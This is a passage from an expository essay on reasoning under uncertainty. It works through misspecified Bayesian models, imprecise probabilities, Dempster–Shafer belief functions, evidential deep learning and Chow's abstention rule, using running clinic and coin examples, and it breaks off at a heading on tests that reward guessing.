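| Ordinary Bayes | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Learning rate of 0.01 | 80% | 70% |
| Predictively oriented posterior | 50.8% | 98% |

The last column shows the drawback of the predictively oriented posterior when the coin does have a bias of 0.8. It is less confident than the ordinary Bayesian posterior, which gives odds of about 10³⁶ to 1. Its weights also describe the best mixture for predicting tosses, so the 50.8% is not the probability that this coin has a bias of 0.8.

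The Bayesian ideal can also be difficult to apply in practice. Li and colleagues wanted to infer which molecules in a cell affect one another, but they had to modify the method because each candidate network has unknown parameters and can't make useful predictions until data constrain those parameters. White and colleagues had to approximate the mixture's predictions for physical models that take a long time to run.

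Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, reach a similar mixture by changing how beliefs move after each observation:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian posterior

Suppose the coin reasoner has even odds and sees a head. The Bayesian posterior for 0.8 is 80%, so with γ = 0.1 the new belief is 53%. If γ shrinks neither too quickly nor too slowly as observations accumulate, the predictions approach those of the best mixture.

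In the coin example, a head would raise a belief of 70% to a Bayesian posterior of 90%, and a tail would lower it to 37%. If the coin is fair, these average about 64%, so the belief tends to fall. At 50%, the posteriors would be 80% and 20%, which average 50%, so the belief tends neither to rise nor to fall. Ordinary Bayesian updating has the same average tendencies, but it moves all the way to the new posterior after each flip, and its belief soon gets stuck near 0 or 1.

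Conservative updating can be worse than ordinary Bayes even when the model is misspecified. Consider a medical case adapted from an example by Bervoets and colleagues. A doctor thinks a test is right 90% of the time, but it is right only two thirds of the time. After many independent tests on a sick patient, ordinary Bayes makes the doctor certain that the patient is sick, which is correct, while conservative updating leaves the probability at 17/24, or 71%. If the doctor has also confused positive results with negative ones, ordinary Bayes makes the doctor wrongly certain that the patient is healthy, while conservative updating settles at a 29% probability of disease.

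If the model is right, conservative updating eventually leads to the truth, but it may take a very long time. If γ is 1 divided by the number of tosses and the coin's true bias is 0.8, the belief in 0.8 would still be only about 95% after a million tosses. If γ stays constant, the belief may never settle in a misspecified model. A belief that settles between hypotheses can be a useful warning, and Bervoets and colleagues suggest using it as a test for misspecification.

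### Hypotheses that nobody has thought of

These repairs still depend on the hypotheses someone has written down. For example, if the only hypotheses are that a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, no mixture of them can give heads a probability of 0.9.

Suppose a patient at the clinic tests positive three times, and the doctor considers only "sick" and "healthy". If the tests' errors are independent, the probability of disease is 98.8%. A colleague then mentions a harmless infection that affects 1% of patients and always triggers the test. Bayes' rule provides no way to add this new hypothesis, because it only reweights hypotheses that already have a prior.

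The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities in this kind of situation. The doctor could therefore give the infection a prior of 1% and split the other 99% between sick and healthy in the old ratio of 1 to 9. After three positive results, the probability of disease is 87% and that of the infection is 12%. Further positive results eventually lower the probability of disease, because the disease sometimes produces a negative result and the infection never does. After 22 positive results, the disease and the infection are about equally probable.

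The doctor needs the original test results to do this calculation. A record with only "98.8% probability of disease" would not be enough, because many different sets of evidence could produce the same figure.

A doctor could also reserve some probability for "something else" from the start, in case the list is incomplete. But to update that probability, the doctor would need to know how likely three positive results are if the cause is something else. That likelihood depends on what that cause is, so any number the doctor assigns is close to a guess.

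### Consequences that nobody has worked out

Bayesian coherence also requires a reasoner to know every logical consequence of its beliefs, a demand philosophers call *logical omniscience*. For example, mathematics determines whether the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7, so the ideal reasoner must give "it is a 7" a probability of 0 or 1. A sensible person who can't calculate the digit would say 10%.

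The Bayesian ideal is especially unrealistic for contradictory inputs. A hospital's guidelines may contain hundreds of rules, two of which conflict only when combined with several others. An ideal reasoner would notice the conflict at once, but no known method can quickly check every large set of yes-or-no statements for consistency. A real program may draw conclusions from contradictory rules for years before anyone finds the conflict.

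Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed one response, *logical induction*, in 2016. It treats probabilities as market prices. A ticket for a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true. A slow but reliable process keeps adding new proofs. The traders are programs that calculate their trades reasonably quickly, and the algorithm sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

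If no fast program can find a pattern in a sequence of distant digits of π, the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 7 approaches 10 cents along the sequence. A persistently higher price would let a trader profit by selling. The prices also become coherent in the limit. However, the theory gives little information about how good they are at any given time, and the published algorithm is far too slow to use.

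### Too many possible worlds

A reasoner may know which calculation to do and still be unable to do it. In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, 100 patients are each either sick or healthy, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible worlds. A computer that checked a billion worlds per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. The sophisticated space also contains the observations. If each patient's test result can be positive, negative or missing, that space has 6¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁷⁸.

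Treating 100 patients as independent reduces the problem to 100 small ones. But if the disease is contagious, that assumption is false and the model is misspecified. Bervoets and colleagues suggest deliberately accepting misspecification to keep the problem manageable. A statistician could choose simple hypotheses whose mixtures can describe the data well, then use conservative updating to find the right mixture.

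Another approach is to draw samples from the posterior instead of calculating it in full. Sampling works well for many models but is not guaranteed to be fast for all of them. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) reports simulations in which standard sampling software failed to converge for 150 of 512 data sets in the hardest case, a regression with 20 unknown parameters.

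### False confidence

Liu and colleagues are mainly concerned with priors that analysts choose for convenience. A wrong prior can be very misleading. For example, if a doctor assumes that 10% of patients are sick when the real rate is 1%, the doctor may report a 50% probability of illness after a positive test, when only 8% of the patients who receive this report are sick.

The influence of the prior usually fades with enough data, but many studies have little. Jewson notes that a wrong likelihood is more troublesome, because more data generally doesn't correct it. The *false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2019) shows that a spread-out posterior can be misleading even when the likelihood is right. If the true value of an unknown quantity is fixed and the prior is spread over a range of values, there are always false statements that will often get a high posterior probability.

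Balch and colleagues studied satellite collisions. Suppose two satellites are on a collision course and will hit each other if their centers pass within 10 meters. If the tracking data leave an uncertainty of about a kilometer in each of two directions, the posterior probability of a collision is at most about 0.005%. An operator might conclude that the satellites are 99.995% safe. Even worse tracking data would lower the collision probability further and make the satellites look safer.

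A Bayesian can reply that the figure is right as an average. If the prior is accurate, only about one in 20,000 pairs of satellites with such data will collide. It is misleading only for the rare pair on a collision course, though this is the pair the operator most needs to find. The disagreement is over whether a guarantee should hold on average over cases drawn from the prior, as a *Bayesian* guarantee does, or for every possible true value, as a *frequentist* guarantee does.

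The test in the opening clinic example has a simple frequentist guarantee, because it is 90% accurate for both sick and healthy patients, whatever the rate of disease. But this accuracy alone doesn't determine how likely a patient with a positive result is to be sick.

Liu and colleagues propose widening or narrowing Bayesian intervals until they have the frequentist guarantee. In their first simulation study, with 100 observations per data set, ordinary Bayesian intervals were adequate when the prior was right but often too narrow when it was wrong, especially in models with many parameters. The adjusted intervals worked in almost all cases. In a second study, with a different kind of model, ordinary Bayesian intervals were usually adequate and sometimes too wide. The risk from a wrong prior therefore depends on the problem. The adjustment requires the likelihood to be right, so it doesn't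 solve the two-bias coin problem.

### What a Bayesian can reply

The obvious fix for the two-bias coin is to add the missing hypothesis that the coin is fair, and even a small prior on it can prevent the failure. If the reasoner had given a fair coin a prior of only one in a million, the odds after 50 heads and 50 tails would be about 4,900 to 1 in favor of the fair coin.

This is harder for complicated models. Grünwald and van Ommen note that allowing every bias between 0.2 and 0.8 solves the coin problem, but that filling the gaps between hypotheses isn't enough in regression. To guarantee learning as quickly as with a correct model, the analyst would have to include every mixture of the existing hypotheses, which is impractical. Jewson adds that even some very complex models may be misspecified.

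A second reply is that a good statistician checks the model against the data. If the coin's bias were 0.8, 10,000 tosses should give about 8,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 40. A count of 5,050 is 74 standard deviations too low. The posterior can't reveal this mismatch because it compares the hypotheses only with one another. Such checks are hard to fit into the Bayesian ideal because they can reject every hypothesis without offering a new one. They may also miss errors that don't affect the feature being checked.

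The third reply is that the rivals have problems of their own. Suppose the clinic's doctor updates conservatively with γ = 1/2, so that a positive test raises the probability of disease from 10% to 30% instead of 50%. A bookmaker who knows this can offer two bets before the test:

- The doctor pays $50 for a ticket worth $100 if the patient is sick. The sale is cancelled if the test is negative.
- The doctor pays $1.80 for a ticket worth $10 if the test is positive.

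Both prices are fair by the doctor's own probabilities. If the test is positive, the bookmaker buys back the first ticket for $30, which the doctor now considers fair. The doctor has lost $20 on that ticket and gained $8.20 on the other, a net loss of $11.80. If the test is negative, the doctor loses $1.80. The philosopher David Lewis devised this kind of argument, a *Dutch book*, to show that anyone who plans to update by a rule other than Bayes' can face a sure loss.

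The argument applies to any rival method that treats its outputs as fair betting prices before and after seeing the evidence. A doctor who suspects the model is wrong could refuse the bets or keep a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

Coherence also protects only against losses that occur under every possible outcome. The reasoner who has become sure of a bias of 0.8 would pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin lands heads. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from this price alone, because the next toss might be a head. But the coin is fair, so the reasoner loses an average of 30 cents per ticket.

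## Can one probability express both ignorance and conflict?

An untested patient and a patient with two conflicting test results can both have a 10% probability of disease. The untested patient's probability is the base rate, and the other patient's is the same because the likelihood ratios of the two results cancel. The doctor is still in a different position with each patient, having no test evidence about the first and conflicting evidence about the second.

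Suppose again that the clinic's batch of test kits may have spoiled, but now with a 50% chance that it gives results at random. A conflict lowers the probability that the batch works to about 26% and leaves the probability of disease at 10%. The difference between the two patients appears when another result from the same batch arrives:

| Earlier results | Probability that the batch works | Probability of disease | After a further positive | After a further negative |
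|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 21% | 4.5% |
| One positive, one negative | 26% | 10% | 15% | 6.7% |

A Bayesian model that tracks both the disease and the batch keeps this difference unless it reports only the 10% and discards the rest. A doctor deciding whether to pay for another test from the batch needs the discarded information.

### The weight of evidence

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished which way evidence points from how much of it there is, which he called its *weight*. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the distinction with two coins. One has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has tossed the other. The probability of heads is 50% for both.

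A *second-order distribution*, which gives a probability to each possible value of a probability, can represent the difference. For a coin that lands heads with unknown probability θ, a common choice is the Beta distribution:

density of θ ∝ θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1)

A Beta(a, b) distribution over θ, the probability of heads, has mean a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so it treats all values of θ as equally plausible. Each head then adds 1 to a and each tail adds 1 to b, so 49 heads and 49 tails lead to Beta(50, 50), which has a narrow peak at one half.

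Conflict can produce a third shape. Suppose nobody has tossed the coin, but two equally credible witnesses have inspected it. One says it lands heads 20% of the time, the other says 80%, and exactly one of them is right.

| Evidence about the coin | Standard deviation of θ | Probability of heads now | After one head | After ten heads in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, Beta(1, 1) | 0.29 | 50% | 67% | 92% |
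| 49 heads and 49 tails, Beta(50, 50) | 0.05 | 50% | 50.5% | 55% |
| Two witnesses who disagree | 0.30 | 50% | 68% | 80% |

Reporting the standard deviation along with the probability separates the well-tested coin from the other two, but it barely separates ignorance from conflict. Reporting the whole distribution separates those two as well.

Defenders of ordinary Bayesian probability can therefore say that it already represents weight, through how far a probability would move in response to new evidence. The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls resistance to such movement *resiliency*. But high resiliency isn't always a sign of good evidence. In the clinic example, further tests from the batch move the 10% less after a conflict because those tests have lost credibility.

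Resiliency also makes no difference to a bet on a single toss. The bet's expected value depends only on the mean of θ, so a Bayesian should be willing to pay the same to bet on any of the three coins, though many people would prefer the well-tested one.

### Sets of probabilities

Daniel Ellsberg made this preference precise in 1961. An urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each of these bets pays the same prize:

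| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. If they are maximizing expected value, the first preference implies that red is more probable than blue. The second implies that blue or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, so blue must be more probable than red. No single set of probabilities is consistent with both preferences.

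The choices make sense if a person keeps every distribution that fits the evidence and judges each bet by its worst case. The worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for bet I compared with 0 for bet II, and 2/3 for bet IV compared with 1/3 for bet III. The main idea of *imprecise probability* is to represent belief by such a set of distributions and update each one by Bayes' rule. The range of 3.6% to 25% for an untested patient, when nobody knows why the test is missing, came from such a set.

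The choices people make in Ellsberg's problems don't prove that rational people need sets of probabilities. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) suggest that people are applying a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet may have influenced the odds. Some experiments have also found the pattern less often than researchers usually assume.

Sets are useful when a doctor doesn't know how two pieces of evidence are related. Suppose each of the clinic's tests is right 90% of the time, but the doctor doesn't know whether their errors tend to occur together. Standard bounds on joint probabilities then imply that both tests are positive in 80 to 90% of sick patients and 0 to 10% of healthy ones. After two positive results, the probability of disease is between 47% and 100%.

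The doctor learns much less from an opposed pair. A positive result followed by a negative one could occur in anywhere from 0 to 10% of sick patients, and the same is true of healthy ones. The likelihood ratio could therefore take any value, and the probability of disease could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. For instance, if false positives come from a harmless antibody that affects every test, healthy patients never get a conflicting pair, so a patient who gets one must be sick. A patient who went untested by accident still has a probability of exactly 10%, so here the set does distinguish conflict from a missing input.

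The range alone doesn't reliably distinguish ignorance from conflict. A doctor who doesn't know how common the disease is would also have a range of 0 to 100% for an untested patient. The statistician Peter Walley tentatively suggested using the width of the range to measure the weight of evidence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this fails when evidence conflicts. Two witnesses who disagree about a coin can produce as wide a range as no witness.

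Evidence also can't narrow a set that starts at 0 to 100%. For every possible posterior, some prior in the set leads to it, so the range after a positive test is still 0 to 100%. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Walley answered that nearly empty priors work well enough. If the doctor starts with 1% to 99%, five independent positive results raise the lower end to 99.8%.

### Evidence that widens the range

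Sets have a stranger property, which statisticians call *dilation*, in which the range of probabilities widens whichever result is observed. Suppose the clinic receives a test strip without its instructions. The doctor knows that the test is 90% accurate but not whether a line means positive or negative, and has no opinion about which is more likely. Before anyone looks at the strip, the probability of disease is 10%. If there is a line, the probability becomes 50% for members of the set that assign probability 1 to a line meaning positive, and 1.2% for those that assign probability 1 to it meaning negative. The range is therefore 1.2% to 50%, and it is the same if there is no line.

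The doctor therefore knows before looking at the strip that she will replace a precise figure with a wide range, whatever the strip shows. The philosopher Roger White used a similar case to argue against sets of probabilities. He reasons that if you know what your opinion will be after you see the evidence, you should already hold it.

Defenders of sets reply that the two ranges only look the same. A member of the set that gives 50% when the strip shows a line gives 1.2% when it doesn't, so the two results change each member's probability differently, and each member's prior is still the average of its posteriors. This reply is right about the sets, but it gives a doctor who sees only the range no reason to look at the strip.

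Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation also conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. Suppose the doctor can buy, for $8, a ticket that pays $100 if the patient is sick. Before the doctor looks at the strip, the probability of sickness is 10%, so the ticket has an expected profit of $2. After looking, a doctor who goes by the worst case would value the ticket at $1.20 and refuse it, and so would pay up to $2 to avoid seeing the strip. A Bayesian who thought the two meanings of the line equally probable would stay at 10% and buy the ticket with or without seeing the strip.

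Dilation may also be a problem for theories that don't use sets of probabilities. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern show that similar losses of opinion count as rational in a much broader class of theories.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would never use a set. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is tempting to say that the probability of toothpaste coming next is not a number but a range, such as 10% to 80%. Elga then offers two bets, one straight after the other, on some claim H with that range:

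- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Anyone who accepts both bets is certain to gain $5, so refusing both is a mistake. But the expected value of bet A runs from −$5 to $12.50 over the range, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Many decision rules for sets of probabilities treat such bets as optional, so they allow a person to refuse both.

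Elga considers several repairs. A person could bet as if the probability were the midpoint, 45%, but the bag seems to justify exact betting odds no better than it justifies an exact probability. If refusing bet A instead narrowed the person's range to 60% to 80%, bet B would become attractive, but the person's opinion would have changed without any new evidence. A rule could forbid refusing both bets, but for someone who cares only about money, bet B has the same consequences whether or not bet A came first, so it is hard to see why the earlier refusal should matter.

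In his 2012 *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga withdrew part of the argument, accepting that a person who maximizes the worst-case expected value and plans ahead will take both bets. If their probability range is 10% to 80%, this person foresees that they would also refuse bet B after refusing bet A, and so gain nothing. If they accept bet A, they will also accept bet B, because refusing it would leave a worst-case expected value of −$5, while accepting it would guarantee $5. But a person who follows this rule will sometimes pay to avoid information.

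Chandler also argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga did not make his case, and Bradley and Steele defend rules that permit refusing both bets. Elga's argument now seems to show that every known rule for acting on a set of probabilities has some drawback, but not that every rule is unacceptable. Sharp probabilities have a drawback too, because someone who holds one must regard at least one side of any bet as acceptable, however little they know. A program that only reports a range to a doctor doesn't have to choose a betting rule, but the doctor still has to decide what to do.

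### Belief functions

*Dempster–Shafer theory*, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, assigns separate amounts to ignorance and conflict. It distributes a total of 1, called *mass*, over sets of one or more answers. Mass on "sick" is evidence for disease, and mass on "sick or healthy" is evidence that doesn't favor either. Total ignorance means putting all the mass on "sick or healthy", rather than 0.5 on "sick" and 0.5 on "healthy".

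*Dempster's rule* combines two sources by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other and assigning the product to the answers that both masses allow. If the two masses have no answer in common, their product counts as conflict. The rule then discards the conflict and rescales the remaining masses to add up to 1.

For the clinic, let a positive result put 8/9 on "sick" and 1/9 on "sick or healthy", and let a negative result do the same for "healthy". These masses reproduce the test's likelihood ratio of 9. Before rescaling, the masses are:

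| Evidence | Sick | Healthy | Sick or healthy | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One positive | 0.89 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| One positive, one negative | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

The single 10% loses this distinction. Rescaling erases much of it, because the last row becomes 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, which looks like a lot of evenly balanced evidence. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) describes a version of the rule that doesn't rescale and keeps the conflict as mass on the empty set.

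A high conflict figure can mean merely that something uncommon has happened. If the base rate is included as another source, with 0.1 on "sick" and 0.9 on "healthy", the rescaled probabilities match those from Bayes' rule, including 10% for both the untested patient and the opposed pair. No mass remains on "sick or healthy" because the base rate puts none there. But one ordinary positive result now disagrees with the base rate and so has a conflict of 0.80, compared with 0.89 for the opposed pair.

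### Two doctors and a tumor

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh. Two doctors agree that a patient has meningitis, a concussion or a brain tumor. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumor. The other assigns 0.99 to a concussion and 0.01 to a tumor. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) goes through the calculation. A tumor is the only diagnosis that both doctors allow, and its combined mass is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict, which the rule discards. It then rescales the mass on a tumor to 0.0001/0.0001 = 1, so it treats as certain a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely.

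One reply is that the rule assumes fully reliable sources. If neither doctor can be wrong, the first has ruled out concussion and the second has ruled out meningitis, so only a tumor is left. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the three diseases have equal prior probabilities and the doctors' numbers are used as likelihoods. The certainty comes from the two zero probabilities, and perfect tests cause a similar problem when they disagree.

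The remedy is then to *discount* each doctor, by moving some mass to "any of the three" in case the doctor is unreliable:

| Mass moved from each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumor | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1% | 49% | 49% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 47% | 47% | 1.0% | 5.3% |

A 1% allowance for error is enough to remove the paradox, but the program has to get that allowance from a source other than the doctors' figures.

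Others reply that nobody should use the rule without checking the level of conflict, which is 0.9999 here. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that checking doesn't repair the rule itself. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) discusses a case in which one of two doctors has no influence on the result, whether the conflict is high or low. Suppose the first doctor puts 0.9 on meningitis and 0.1 on "meningitis or concussion", while the second divides her mass among a tumor, "meningitis or concussion" and "any of the three". Dempster's rule returns exactly the first doctor's opinion, however much mass the second puts on a tumor, as long as it is less than 1.

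This case shows that a warning based on conflict alone isn't enough. The problem has the same source as in Zadeh's example, however, because the first doctor has ruled out a tumor completely. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival rule, objects that Rolf Haenni, a defender of Dempster's rule, solved a modified version of Zadeh's example rather than the original. That may be so, but the original assumes that two doctors who almost entirely disagree are both infallible, and real doctors are fallible.

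### Uncertainty that more data could remove

Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty differently, into *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome itself, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the learner's lack of knowledge. More data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) describes epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the true probability.

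A second-order distribution lets one measure both. The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy over the possible values of θ is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. All three coins have a total of 1 bit:

| Evidence about the coin | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 49 heads and 49 tails | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |
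| Two witnesses who disagree | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |

The split separates the well-tested coin from the others, but ignorance and conflict come out the same to two decimal places.

"More data" here means more patient records, not more tests on the same patient. Bengs and colleagues count a lack of informative features as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. If the clinic has records of millions of patients whose tests went missing by accident, a model can learn that exactly 10% of them are sick. More records of that kind wouldn't help, so the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, even though the doctor could reduce it by ordering the test. The same is true of patients with conflicting results if the records include enough of them. A model with no epistemic uncertainty may therefore still lack an important input.

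### Evidential deep learning

Estimating epistemic uncertainty usually requires a distribution over networks or an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained networks, and both take a lot of computation. *Evidential deep learning* trains one network to output a second-order distribution directly. For each answer, the network outputs a positive number αᵢ instead of a probability. These numbers are the parameters of a *Dirichlet* distribution, which is a Beta distribution when there are two answers. The predicted probability of each answer is its αᵢ divided by the sum of all the αs, and the sum is supposed to show how much evidence the network has.

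The difficulty is what to reward in training. An early approach averages an ordinary score, such as the Brier score, over the network's second-order distribution. For a coin, with y equal to 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the penalty is then

E[(θ − y)²] = (mean of θ − y)² + variance of θ

The variance only adds to the penalty. A network incurs a penalty of 0.333 per toss if it reports Beta(1, 1), 0.252 if it reports Beta(50, 50), and 0.250 if it reports complete certainty that the coin is fair. Complete certainty is already the best report after one head and one tail. Bengs and colleagues conclude that the learner will report full certainty regardless of the sample size.

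*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) argues that there seems to be no score that rewards honest reports of second-order distributions the way proper scoring rules reward honest reports of probabilities. A coin example suggests why. Someone whose belief about a coin is Beta(1, 1) and someone whose belief is Beta(50, 50) both expect heads half the time, so on a single toss every possible report has the same expected score for both. No score can therefore make each person's own distribution their uniquely best report. Two tosses of the same coin would distinguish the beliefs, because the first gives two heads a probability of 33% and the second about 25%. But training data often contain only one outcome for each input.

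Most methods therefore add a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from a flat distribution. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out what a wide class of these methods learns. (They also report an error in the proofs of the 2022 paper, though their own analysis supports similar criticism.) With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best output for an input x is

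αᵢ = 1 + (1/λ) × P(answer i | x)

Suppose λ is 0.01. Half of the clinic's patients with a positive test are sick, so the ideal output for them is (51, 51), as if the network had been trained on 100 such patients. The ideal output would be the same if it had been trained on 20 million. The designer's choice of λ therefore sets the apparent amount of evidence. For a single coin, setting λ to 1 divided by the number of tosses would give the correct Bayesian posterior, but a network uses the same λ for common and rare kinds of patients.

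The untested patient and the opposed pair both have a 10% probability of disease, so the formula gives the same ideal output, (11, 91), for both. Reporting two numbers instead of one therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Shen and colleagues trained these networks on increasing amounts of data. Accuracy rose, but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the learned uncertainty with a reference distribution.

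Evidential networks have nevertheless done well at recognizing out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those in training. Shen and colleagues explain this by treating the sum of the αs as a familiarity score, which training raises for familiar inputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, detection improved as they lowered λ, even to 0.0001, which trains the network to output a total equivalent to 10,000 observations for each familiar image. The sum can therefore help detect unfamiliar inputs even when it is meaningless as an amount of evidence.

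Their remedy is to train several networks on random subsets of the data and then train a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This method performed best or nearly best in their tests, and its epistemic uncertainty behaved as it should, but training the extra networks takes more computation. It also relies on the networks disagreeing about unfamiliar inputs. If all the networks had learned to treat an empty test field as a negative result, they would all output 1.2%, and the spread would be close to zero.

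The dispute has since moved towards what evidential deep learning is still useful for. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to clicks on ranked results, accepts that its training doesn't in theory lead to the right shape of distribution. It uses the output as a heuristic, with an entropy bonus and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. Other researchers are still trying to give the method a firmer basis. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), for example, takes a Bayesian perspective. On the evidence so far, a low total from an evidential network is a reason to recheck the input, but a high total doesn't show that the network has much evidence about the patient.

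## When should a system answer from its prior, abstain, ask or guess?

If the clinic's doctors skip a test for reasons unrelated to the patient's health, a program should assign the patient the prior 10% probability of disease, whatever it does next. It could answer "healthy" from the prior alone, abstain, ask for the test, or guess, which means giving an answer so uncertain that abstaining would be better if it carried no penalty. The best choice depends on the probability of disease and on the value of a right answer, a mistake and a delay.

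### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for abstaining in 1970. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −k and abstaining scores 0. If the most probable answer has probability p, the expected score for giving it is

p − k(1 − p) = (1 + k)p − k

This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). For an untested patient, the most probable answer is "healthy", at 90%:

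| Penalty k | Threshold | Expected score for "healthy" | Best action without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.90 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | Answer |
| 4 | 80% | 0.50 | Answer |
| 19 | 95% | −1.00 | Abstain |

The prior alone therefore justifies an answer at a penalty of 4 but not at a penalty of 19. If the two kinds of mistake have different penalties, each answer has its own threshold. For example, if the penalty is 19 points for overlooking a disease and 1 point for a false alarm, "healthy" needs a probability above 95%, while "sick" needs a probability above only 50%.

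The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a model's behavior how heavily it penalizes mistakes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* fits a model's chance of abstaining as a function of its confidence and the question's difficulty, then derives the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. If that confidence is 80%, the model behaves as if it lost 4 points for each mistake.

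Under Chow's rule, a missing or contradictory input is not in itself a reason to abstain. At a penalty of 4, the program should answer "healthy" both for a patient with one positive and one negative result and for an untested patient, because each has a 10% probability of disease. It should abstain after a single positive result, even though that is an ordinary input, because the probability is then 50%. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, instead recommends abstaining if a question is ambiguous or incomplete, or if the system's sources conflict. This is reasonable for many open questions, where a missing detail leaves no answer very probable. But as a general rule, it would reject good answers whenever the remaining evidence is strong enough to support them.

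### What a test is worth

Asking for more evidence is worthwhile if it raises the expected score by more than it costs. At a penalty of 4, the program expects 0.50 if it answers "healthy" without a test. With a test, there are two cases:

- The result is negative for 82% of patients, of whom 81 in 82 are healthy. The program answers "healthy", which contributes 0.81 − 4 × 0.01 = 0.77 to the expected score.
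- The result is positive for 18% of patients, half of whom are sick. Neither answer reaches the 80% threshold, so the program abstains, which contributes 0.

The expected score with the test is 0.77, so the test is worth doing if running it deducts less than 0.27 from the score. At a penalty of 19, the program would abstain without the test, and the test raises the expected score by 0.81 − 19 × 0.01 = 0.62. At a penalty of 0 or 1, the test doesn't raise the expected score, because the program can do just as well by telling everyone they are healthy. The test reduces entropy by the same average amount at every penalty, so a fall in uncertainty doesn't by itself make a question worth asking.

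The figure of 0.27 applies if the program can ask only once. After a positive result, a second test with independent errors would make one answer 90% probable whether it came out positive or negative, so it would be worth 0.50. The option of a second test makes the first worth doing at a cost of up to about 0.31 per test. After a negative result, a second test is worth nothing, because even a positive would only bring the probability of disease back to 10%, and the program would still answer "healthy".

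The program could also ask a colleague why the test is missing. Suppose again that doctors either skip patients who look healthy or spare the critically ill, and that the two explanations were equally probable before anyone knew whether this patient had been tested. Given that the test is missing, the first explanation has a 70% probability and implies a 3.6% chance of disease. The second implies a 25% chance. With a penalty of 4, the program would answer if it learned that the first explanation was correct and abstain if it learned that the second was. Its expected score would be 0.575, which is 0.075 more than without asking.

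Asking can also have a different value for two patients with the same probability of disease. Suppose again there is a 50% chance that the batch of test kits has spoiled. At a penalty of 9, another test from the batch is worth 0.36 for an untested patient but only 0.19 for one with contradictory results, because the contradiction makes it more likely that the batch has spoiled.

### When to guess

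Guessing is right if mistakes carry no penalty or if the system has to choose. A nurse who must send each patient to one of two wards can't abstain, and should pick the ward with the better expected outcome even if the probabilities are close.

A good guess is the most probable answer, not a random one. Suppose 10% of untested patients are sick. A program that guesses "sick" for a random 10% of them and "healthy" for the rest is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, while one that always guesses "healthy" is right 90% of the time. Anyone who uses the answer also needs to know it is a guess, because otherwise a clerk may file it as a diagnosis.

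### Tests that reward guessing

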